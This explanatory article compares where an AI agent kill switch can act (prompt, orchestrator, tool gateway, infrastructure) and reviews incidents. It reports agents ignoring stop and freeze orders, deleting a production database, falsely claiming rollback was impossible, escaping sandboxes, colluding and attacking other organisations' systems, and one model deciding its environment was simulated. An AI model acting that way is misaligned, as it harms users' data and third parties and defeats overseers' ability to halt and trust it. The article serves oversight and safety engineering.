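# Where to enforce a kill switch for AI agents: prompt, orchestrator, gateway or infrastructure

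## What an agent kill switch is and the four places it can act

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as editing a file, querying a database or sending money. An agent kill switch is any mechanism that lets a person or a monitoring program halt the agent while it is running. The idea is much older than AI. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, a paper on halting harmful web-browsing agents, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) group it with industrial controls such as emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. They point out that in all of these, the ability to halt a process lies outside the process.

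An operator can try to stop an AI agent by writing "stop" into the conversation, setting a flag in the software that runs the agent's loop, blocking its calls at a proxy, or cutting off its processes, credentials or network. Writing "stop" works only if the model follows the text. In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit violated a code freeze (a ban on changes to code and live systems) that existed only as text.

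### The agent loop

A language model only produces output. *How tool use works*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Another program, the orchestrator, has to carry out the action. Many engineers call it a harness or a framework, and it runs the following loop.

1. The orchestrator assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read at this step: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the record of earlier steps.
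2. It sends the context to the model, which often runs on another company's servers.
3. The model returns either a finished answer or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that contains a tool's name and the arguments for it.
4. The orchestrator executes the call, or passes it to the software that will.
5. It appends the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

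In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call in it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers a toolkit that also lets developers cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but both caps default to "no limit". Unless developers set a cap or build another way to stop the run, when it ends depends on the model's output.

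The loop causes two problems for anyone trying to interrupt it with words. The model reads new text only when the orchestrator calls it, so a "stop" typed while a tool is running has to wait at least until the next model call. The context also has a maximum size. Bolin writes that once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Engineers call this compaction, and it can drop an instruction from early in the conversation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's service for hosting agents, warns that choices about what to keep can be irreversible and that it is hard to know in advance what later steps will need.

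### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refund requests through Stripe, a payments company. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $40 back.

The orchestrator puts her message into the context, next to the shop's refund policy and the description of a tool named, say, create_refund. The model returns a call to that tool with the number of the original payment and the amount, 40. No money has moved yet, because the call is still only text in the orchestrator's memory. The orchestrator can run the call, discard it or hold it until a person approves it.

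If the orchestrator runs the call, it sends it to the tool gateway, a proxy between the agent and its tools that can allow or refuse each call. (In a simpler system without a gateway, the orchestrator contacts Stripe directly.) The gateway checks whether its rules let this agent issue refunds and whether $40 is under the limit. It can also supply the credential. In the hosting service that Anthropic describes, a proxy receives a token tied to the agent's session, fetches the real credential from a separate vault and makes the outside call itself, so the orchestrator never holds the credential. If the shop used this design, the gateway could refuse a refund and the agent would have no key of its own to get around the refusal.

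Stripe then receives a request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account. Stripe's *API keys* explains that the company uses the key to authenticate each request and returns an error for any request without a valid one. If the key is valid and has the right permission, Stripe creates the refund, deducts the $40 from the shop's available balance and returns a record of the refund to the orchestrator. The orchestrator adds the record to the context and calls the model again, and the agent moves on to the next customer.

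### Where each stop acts

A stop can catch this refund at four places.

| Layer | Where it acts on the refund's path | What a stop looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt layer | In the text the model reads, before it returns the call | An operator writes "issue no more refunds" |
| Orchestrator | Before the next model call, or between the model's output and the execution of the call | A flag that the loop checks, or a cancel button |
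| Tool gateway | Between the orchestrator and Stripe | A rule that refuses create_refund for this agent |
| Infrastructure layer | In the processes, credentials, databases, networks and model servers on which everything else depends | Someone kills the orchestrator's process or expires the Stripe key |

The prompt layer covers every rule or stop that exists as text in the model's context, wherever the text came from. Lee and colleagues distinguish failures of delivery, where the text never reaches the model (for instance because the software cut it to save space), from failures of compliance, where the model reads the text but the agent carries on. They had text in web pages in mind, but the distinction applies equally well to an operator's typed "stop".

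An orchestrator can refuse a tool call or end the run, and refusing a call leaves the agent's loop running. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer attach hooks, small pieces of code that can block a tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic, the model then receives a rejection message as the result of the call, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the shop blocks create_refund and the agent also has a tool for issuing store credit, the next call may well be for $40 of store credit. A gateway that only refuses calls has the same weakness, and it cannot stop the loop.

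The infrastructure layer is the broadest of the four, and the effect of a stop there depends heavily on what the operator shuts off. Expiring the Stripe key ends the refunds, but the agent can go on reading customers' messages and writing replies. Killing a process can do less than it seems to. In Anthropic's hosting service, the orchestrator runs apart from the sandbox, the container where the model's code runs. If the sandbox dies, the orchestrator reports a failed tool call to the model, and if the model tries again, a new sandbox can start from a standard recipe.

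Not everyone would call all four of these kill switches. TechTarget, a technology publisher, reserves the term for a control system separate from both the orchestrator and the model's reasoning, arguing that an agent that can ignore a stop command will do so. That excludes the prompt layer and a plain flag in the orchestrator. It also assumes that models will ignore instructions to stop, when only experiments can show how often they do. The broad sense of the term is more useful for comparing layers, since operators do rely on prompt instructions and flags.

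### Three meanings of "stop"

An operator who presses a stop button may want any of three results, and a mechanism that delivers one can miss the others.

The plainest is that the agent takes no new steps: no further model calls and no further tool calls. Ending the loop achieves this.

Ending the loop does not, however, stop an in-flight action, meaning a call that the orchestrator sent before the stop took effect. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which many agents connect to their tools, includes a cancellation message. The message names the request to cancel, and the server that receives it should stop work and free the resources it was using. But the server may ignore the message if the request cannot be cancelled or if the work has already finished, which can happen before the message arrives. The cancelling side should ignore any response that comes in afterwards. So an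 orchestrator could cancel the kettle refund, have the refund go through anyway, and discard the confirmation.

With payments, for example, a connection may close before the client receives a response, so the client doesn't know the outcome, according to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*. Refunds can also be delayed. If the shop's balance doesn't cover a card refund, Stripe keeps the refund pending until it does, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. A refund that the agent requested on Monday could then go out on Thursday, after the shop had shut the agent down.

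The remaining sense of "stop" is that the agent does not start again. Engineers build long-running systems to recover from crashes, and a kill can look just like a crash. When an orchestrator fails in the hosting service that Anthropic describes, a new one can read the session's log, which is kept outside the failed process, and resume from the last event. Killing the process is therefore a weak stop unless the operator also closes the session. Caps on the number of rounds have a similar but smaller gap. In one input mode of Anthropic's toolkit, a user's message that is still waiting when the agent hits its cap starts a new turn and resets the count to zero.

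Restarting an agent can repeat an action that was in progress when it stopped. Stripe lets a client attach an idempotency key, a unique value that identifies one intended operation. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that if the operation succeeded but the client didn't receive the response, a retry with the same key returns the stored result. A request with a new key can start a second operation, so an agent that restarts without a record of whether the kettle refund went through, and sends a new request for it, may refund the customer twice.

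*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, proposes a "stand-down drill" that checks whether an agent ordered to stop can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. This is a better test than asking whether the agent acknowledged the order, but a complete drill would also have to check later whether anything has restarted.

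No kill switch undoes what the agent has already done. For example, Stripe gives shops "a very short window" to cancel a card refund from its web dashboard, according to *Canceling a refund*. Under the rules in Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, a shop can cancel a refund through the API only while its status is "requires_action", which only some payment methods produce. If neither option is available, the shop has to create a new charge, which the customer may not pay.

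### What to ask of each layer

Five questions apply to a stop at any of the four layers.

- Does it depend on the model's cooperation? Text does. An out-of-band stop, a signal that software handles without passing it through the model, does not.
- What can it reach? A stop covers only the paths on which it sits. In Codex, Bolin writes, the sandbox that OpenAI supplies applies to the command-line tool that comes with Codex, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If the refund agent also had a command line and found a Stripe key in some file, it could send refunds that never passed through the gateway.
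- How fast is it? TechTarget asks for a response within fractions of a second, and prefers systems that push the stop signal out at once over systems that poll, or check for a signal at intervals. An agent that issues a refund every two seconds gets through fifteen of them in a 30-second polling interval.
- How narrowly can it be aimed? TechTarget's examples range from a hard stop, which ends network connections and containers and revokes keys, to a quarantine that suspends one session and lets it resume later. The credential sets a limit here. With the restricted keys in Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, the shop can give the agent a key that carries only the permissions it needs, and expire that key alone. If the agent shares the key that runs the shop's checkout, the shop cannot cut off the agent without cutting off its customers.
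- What happens when the control itself breaks? A control fails open if it then allows actions, and fails closed if it refuses them.

A gateway that checks each agent against a list of disabled agents may lose its connection to the list. If it fails open, it passes every refund, including those from an agent that the shop disabled an hour ago. If it fails closed, it refuses every refund, and customers with broken kettles have to wait. TechTarget recommends a form of failing closed, in which the agent drops into a locked or limited mode when it loses its connection to the control system.

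Credentials with an expiry date stop working even if nobody sends a stop signal. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". When an agent connects to Stripe's tool server on behalf of a user, the token that renews its access expires after 14 days, according to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A 14-day limit helps with forgotten agents but is no use in an emergency.

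### Words that vary

Writers use the same terms for different layers. OpenClaw, a system that lets people run agents through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, has a component named the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as one long-lived central process that holds the messaging connections and through which clients start agent runs. In the terms used for the refund agent, it belongs to the orchestrator, so shutting it down is different from blocking a tool call at a gateway. The developers recommend having the operating system's service manager restart the Gateway automatically, so it may start again if someone only kills the process.

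The term "timeout" also needs care, because a timeout may not stop the agent. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a 30-second default timeout on a command that waits for an agent to finish. When it expires, the command stops waiting but the agent keeps running, under a separate limit that defaults to 48 hours.

Lee and colleagues use "external" in a way that could mislead a security engineer. Their external kill switch is text that a defender plants in web pages or tool outputs for the agent to read. Their internal kill switch is any change to the agent itself, including its standing instructions and its weights (the numbers set in training). The external version sits outside the agent's software but acts at the prompt layer, because it halts nothing unless the model responds to the text. A gateway rule is external in a much stronger sense because it doesn't depend on the model's response.

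"Kill switch" also has a broader meaning in politics. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew. The shop with the refund agent only needs a way to halt one agent in its own software and accounts.

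## Cases in which agents were told to stop and carried on

In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. The user, Jason Lemkin, had ordered the freeze in the chat, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, sent an agent several messages from her phone telling it to stop clearing out her email, but it carried on until she got to the computer it was running on. Both accounts come mainly from the users, who posted screenshots at the time.

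### The Replit code freeze

People use Replit to build software in the browser by describing what they want to an agent, which is called vibe coding. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run subscription-software businesses, and he was building an app for it. He says he is not a coder, so he worked only through prompts.

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) uses Lemkin's posts on X to trace the build, which began on 10 July. By 13 July the agent had started adding invented people to the app's data and had overwritten its database without asking. Two days later Lemkin was isolating each day's changes to protect what already worked. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he then complained that the agent had hidden bugs behind fake data and fake reports for a whole day. By the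 time the agent deleted the production database, Lemkin had four or five days of evidence that it made changes he had not asked for.

Lemkin responded with written instructions to freeze changes. One read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Another told the agent always to show its proposed changes before making them, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Lemkin also said he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, though it isn't clear what he was warning against. In his company's account, on SaaStr, the warnings were about the freeze. The Register takes the remark from a video in which he also described a database of 4,000 fictional people, so he may have meant the fake data.

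The deletion happened late on 17 July or early on 18 July. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", that they had still rewritten the app's core pages by the end of the day, and that the agent had then deleted the production database, which holds live data. The agent gave the command as "npm run db:push". "npm run" starts a script defined in the project's files, and a script called db:push usually changes the database's tables to match the definitions in the code.

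The agent reported deleting data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and SaaStr gives the same counts. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called the deletion "unacceptable".

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both statements were false, and Lemkin recovered his data using the rollback.

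He resumed building on 19 July. On 20 July he posted that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. Seconds later, in the first exchange of the day, the agent broke the freeze again, according to posts quoted in The Register. Two days earlier, the agent had listed the instructions it had violated. Either that list was no longer in its context or it did not change the agent's behavior.

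### Why nothing enforced the freeze

A software team can set a freeze in the system that stores or deploys its code, which then refuses everyone's changes until somebody lifts the freeze. Lemkin's freeze existed only in the model's context, and no software checked the agent's tool calls against it. The orchestrator had no frozen state he could switch on, no gateway refused writes to the database, and the agent's connection worked on live data. SaaStr concludes that Replit's architecture made a true freeze "simply impossible".

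The chat window made things worse because users could only discuss an idea with the agent in the mode where it could also change the app. If a user froze the code and then asked a question, the agent received the question with all its tools still working. Lemkin was also rewriting core pages with the agent on the same day he complained of broken freezes, which suggests that the freeze went on and off during the conversation. The model had to infer from the text whether the freeze applied at that moment.

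Outsiders can't tell how hard that inference was. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Some later request could have read like permission. I wouldn't put much weight on that possibility, since Masad never disputed the freeze and answered that Replit had "heard the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear". But it is still an argument against keeping a freeze in chat, because a software flag is either on or off and nobody has to interpret it.

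The freeze could fail this badly because Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and live customers. According to Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, sharing one database simplified changes but risked problems when users deployed their apps. A beginner who added a phone-number field while testing, for example, didn't have to add it again for the live app. But a command that a programmer would happily run on a test copy ran on the only copy of the data. Lemkin accepted some of the blame because he had never imagined that testing and live customers shared a database.

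### What Replit changed, and at which layer

Masad announced a set of repairs on 20 July, and they act in very different places.

| Repair | Layer | Effect if Lemkin had had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate development and production databases | Infrastructure | The agent's command would have hit test data |
| Planning-only mode | Orchestrator, if the software withholds the editing tools | He could have talked to the agent without letting it edit |
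| Improved one-click restore | Infrastructure, after the damage | A simpler recovery of the same data |
| Forced search of Replit's documentation | Prompt layer | The agent might have told him that rollback existed |

Separating the development and production databases is the strongest of these changes. It also came first, on the Monday after the deletion, according to *From vibe coding to vibe planning* (Sawers, 2025). Replit's *Development and production* describes the current arrangement, in which the agent cannot modify the production database. Its sessions connect to the development database, and it reads live data through a read-only replica. These restrictions apply regardless of what text is in the model's context.

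Replit promises that its agent can't modify production, but some paths remain open. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as deleted columns, to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning. The promise also covers only the database that Replit manages. An app can use an outside database, with its connection details in Replit's store for secrets, which the agent can check, so that database needs its own limits. Some copied apps also kept sharing a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

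The separation also does not enforce the freeze, because an agent that can reach only test data can still rewrite every page of the app after its user has told it to change nothing.

Masad promised the planning-only mode for that, and Replit (2025) announced it on 5 September. In the version that Replit's *Plan Mode* describes, the user picks the mode from a menu and can then discuss the project without any change to its code or data. Pressing "Start building" approves the plan and switches the agent back to building. The guide doesn't explain how the software prevents changes. Sawers quotes the head of developer experience at Continue.dev, another coding assistant, who describes its plan mode as "restricting tool access to read-only operations". The orchestrator enforces a mode like that by refusing to carry out a call to edit a file, even if the model returns one.

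Lemkin was pleased with the repairs overall ("Mega improvements - love it!") but didn't think the planning mode resolved his complaint. SaaStr grants that the mode would have let him keep asking questions during the freeze, but says it "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". The account doesn't explain why, but the judgement makes sense because a planning mode restrains one agent in one conversation, while a freeze is supposed to protect the code. As soon as the user returns to building for one small fix, the agent can edit everything again, and the rest of the freeze depends on written instructions.

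Replit's later design strengthens his objection. In *Plan vs build mode*, Replit tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they want a plan without implementation. A typed shortcut remains, but it is optional and opens a planning skill. Unless a software check also enforces the request, a user who wants the agent to hold off can again only ask it to in the chat.

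The restore feature works after the fact, so it can't stop an agent. It also restores less than "one-click" suggests. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, restoring live data returns the database to its state at a chosen time but doesn't change the app. To make the app match, the user has to roll it back separately and publish it again.

### Backups that were there all along

Some readers blamed Lemkin for the fuss. The Stack called the incident a storm in a teacup and questioned whether "production" was the right word for a quickly built pet project. It also quoted Replit's quick-start documentation, which already described a rollback that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and covers database changes. On this view, Lemkin could have read the documentation instead of believing the chatbot.

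He has conceded much of this. He told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's claim that the data was gone. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* also reports that he called it a demo app with real data in it and estimated his loss at about 100 hours of work.

The reply is right about the recovery, since a documented backup restored the data. But the agent still broke the freeze by running a command while commands were banned, and it did so again on 20 July. Many actions also can't be undone from a backup. If the agent had emailed each of the 1,206 executives, restoring a checkpoint would not have recalled the messages.

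The documented rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context", according to the text that The Stack quotes. It would therefore remove a freeze that the user typed in the chat after the checkpoint, along with the damage, and the user would have to type the freeze again.

### What the agent's confession is worth

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's own explanation. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions, it answered 95 out of 100. Headlines turned this into a story of an agent that panicked and then lied to hide what it had done.

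The explanation is weak evidence for any of that. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze. A model given an accusing question and a record of the deletion in its context will tend to produce text that fits both. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, says more generally that a model predicts what "sounds right". Nothing in the exchange shows that the sentence about panic describes the process that produced the command.

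Some of the agent's other statements from the same episode were demonstrably wrong. It said that a rollback was impossible, and it wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had started the app about a week earlier. Masad attributed the rollback claim to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation, which would make the claim a guess. Replit later attributed it to hallucination, according to SFist.

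In the confession quoted by heise online, the agent said, oddly, that it ran the command because it "saw the database appeared empty". Either something had already emptied the database, or a faulty query had returned nothing. Server logs, unlike the agent's account of its own feelings, could show which happened. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV.

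### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, the system for running agents through messaging apps, on a Mac mini at home. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), she first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough that she trusted it with her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

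The agent began deleting. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot, which shows these messages from her:

| Time | Yue's message |
| --- | --- |
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

Commands kept appearing in the chat throughout. One included a comment describing a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except items on a keep list, and another was to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, which gave her access only to the prompt layer, so she ran to the Mac mini and terminated it at the infrastructure layer.

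Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary dropped her instruction to wait. That is plausible, since compaction can lose early instructions and the agent had followed the instruction on the smaller inbox. But this is her own inference, and she published no logs that would confirm it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events only as having "reportedly" happened.

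Compaction could account for the missing rule, but a summary made before Yue sent her four messages can't have dropped them. The orchestrator may have held the messages in a queue until the agent finished its run, so that the model never read them in time, or the model may have read them and returned more delete commands anyway. These two explanations match the distinction that Lee and colleagues drew between failures of delivery and of compliance. The screenshot doesn't show which one occurred, and Yue couldn't have told from her phone. A developer can fix a queue in the orchestrator, but better delivery wouldn't help with a model that reads "stop" and continues. OpenClaw's software can also act on certain stop phrases without consulting the model, but none of her messages triggered this.

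### How much a few incidents can tell

Neither Lemkin nor Yue was running a company's hardened system, but developers have reported similar behaviour in their own models, which suggests that user carelessness doesn't fully explain the two cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model designed for long-running tasks had posted to public GitHub, the code-sharing site, against its instructions.

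These cases show that deployed agents do break stated rules, including rules that a user has repeated in capitals. They don't show how often, because nobody publishes a count of the sessions in which a user typed a freeze and the agent respected it, and those sessions don't make the news. Ten reports a year of agents ignoring a stop could come from a hundred attempts, which would make typed stops nearly useless, or from ten million, which would make them very reliable. The number of articles doesn't indicate the frequency either, because nearly all the coverage of the Replit case draws on the same posts by Lemkin and the same reply from Masad.

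There are hints that text rules work much of the time. Wilfred Kasekende, a developer quoted by Sawers, used to add "Do not code, just make suggestions" to his prompts and found that this generally worked, although other users reported inconsistent results. Controlled experiments can measure how often such rules work, because the experimenter knows how many times the agent received the instruction.

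Yue's test on a toy inbox is the more useful warning for anyone deciding whether to trust a typed rule. The agent passed, but if her account is right, the test could not have caught the failure, because the small inbox never filled the context and so never triggered the compaction that removed the rule.

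## Cases in which technical barriers failed, and how the agents were stopped

A model can ignore a freeze that exists only as text, like Lemkin's at Replit, but not a rule enforced in software, although software barriers can fail or be misconfigured. In 2026, such problems let agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing get into other organisations' systems. Both companies could halt their agents once they knew what was happening, but finding out took them anywhere from days to three months.

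### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped the sandbox broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

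The agents' written instructions failed as well as the technical barrier. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions told each agent to attack its target only through one specified flaw. OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was out of scope.

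OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. One possible reason is that an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test.

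On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. This time OpenAI did act at the infrastructure layer. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and closed the openings it had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again. The stop had worked while it lasted, but OpenAI then restarted the same kind of test behind a barrier that agents could still get through.

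The attack on Hugging Face began early on Saturday 11 July. Once the agents could run commands on one of its machines, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several clusters of servers. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process killed them, since it saw no sign that so many agents expected to run out of budget together. Without a known cause, the stop can't be credited to either company as a use of a kill switch.

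Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without yet knowing whose agents these were. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' teams made contact.

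But this only denied the agents access to Hugging Face and could not end their loops, which ran on OpenAI's side. METR describes one agent whose requests began to fail. The agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and planned to wait for it to recover.

Six days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity, this time inside OpenAI's internal systems. Responders began to stop the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between the alert and then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI learned from this that its incident and Hugging Face's were probably part of the same attack.

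Stopping the agents took several steps. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from launching, and initially denied the sandboxes any outbound network access. By 23 July OpenAI believed that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models. It later found one more saved version, which it shut down on 29 July.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

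Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured test environment, run by another company, that left the models with internet access. Anthropic was intentionally running the models without their cyber safeguards at the time.

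The earliest of the three incidents dates from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began reading its test transcripts on 23 July, suspended all cyber evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The earliest incident therefore went unnoticed for about three months, although the evidence was in the transcripts, and Anthropic found it within about a day of starting to read them.

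In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This seems fair, since bad news from a competitor prompted the review. Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

The letter also quotes Anthropic's account of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, which recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A written rule against attacking real systems might have done little here, because the model had concluded that the systems weren't real.

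The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Three incidents in that many runs gives a rate, which the stories of ignored chat instructions lack, but the rate doesn't measure how well a barrier holds against an agent that is trying to get out. Many of the runs may have had no opening to find, or a task that gave the model no reason to look for one.

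Some coverage groups these incidents with one in which no barrier failed, reported on 4 August by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that case too, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### The Medicare portal and the September training run

On 18 June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, so it was still unaware of it while responders were dealing with the attack in July.

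The last case has the shortest known delay. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to the agents' probing of US government sites over the summer, so the September run may not have been the only cause.

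This happened after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its network controls. A restriction failed again, but OpenAI reported far smaller consequences than in July.

### What the companies switched off

In July OpenAI had to find and end particular runs, but the September pause covered the affected training run as well as other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for the most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model to get output from it.) The press read this as a pause of all training, though the wording could also mean that only work involving tools had to stop.

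Removing tools leaves the model running but unable to act. It can still answer questions and even return tool calls, but the orchestrator can't carry them out. The refund agent, for example, could keep drafting replies to customers, but it couldn't issue refunds, send emails or query the database. Nobody has to work out which agent is misbehaving, because none of them can act. However, all legitimate work that needs tools also stops, including much of the training at a company that trains agents.

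The phrase "defined broadly" matters because an agent without a command line or browser may still have a connection that nobody thought of as a tool. A pause that covers only a narrow list of tools would leave that connection open.

Anthropic paused the kinds of work that had gone wrong. It stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks. OODA Loop adds that some of these environments were still paused when Anthropic published its account, pending manual review or better monitoring. The external evaluations had resumed by 31 August, according to Reuters. OpenAI had paused some of its training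 for two weeks in August, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

All of these were precautions against a next incident. None of them could shorten the one that had led to it.

### Finding out took longer than stopping

| Case | Start | When the company knew | Stop, and its layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, defending its own systems | 11 July | By 13 July | 13 July: credentials revoked, machines rebuilt (infrastructure) |
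| OpenAI, halting its own agents | 8 July, back on the internet | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 19–20 July: runs ended, test blocked, network cut (infrastructure) |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | 23–24 July | 23 July: all cyber evaluations suspended, too late for the runs in question |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | No stop aimed at it before August |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | Run stopped (infrastructure), then tool use paused (orchestrator or gateway) |

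In the second row, responders began to end the runs about 281 hours after the agents returned to the internet. Less than six of those hours came after the alert, so a perfect switch, pressed the instant the alert arrived, would have shortened the period by about 2%. It would not have helped Hugging Face, where the attack had ended six days before.

The remaining hours still mattered to OpenAI, because agents read the 956 secrets during them. An agent this fast can do a lot of harm in each hour that people hesitate after finding out what it is doing. In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, the speed of the switch hardly mattered.

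Security practitioners raised this objection when CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched a product named AI Kill Switch. It lets security teams terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from launching again and cut it off from their company's network. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga accepts that a kill switch is a brake but says that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did.

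George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, had already argued for the switch at the launch, so he wasn't replying directly to Parnes. He compared it to a car's airbags, which are necessary even when the car works as designed. That is a good argument for having a switch, because after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders needed some way to end the runs, and without one the agents would have continued. But an airbag has a sensor that detects the crash and triggers it. A switch that a person must press has no such sensor, and Parnes's objection is about detection. CrowdStrike sells the switch as part of a platform that monitors agents, so its customers get some detection too, and the quality of that detection will matter more than the speed of the switch.

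On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had an alert, had traced it to the right test, and could have ended the run, but did not decide to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of failure alongside the signs that OpenAI missed. IANS, a firm that advises security teams, refers to this failure in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

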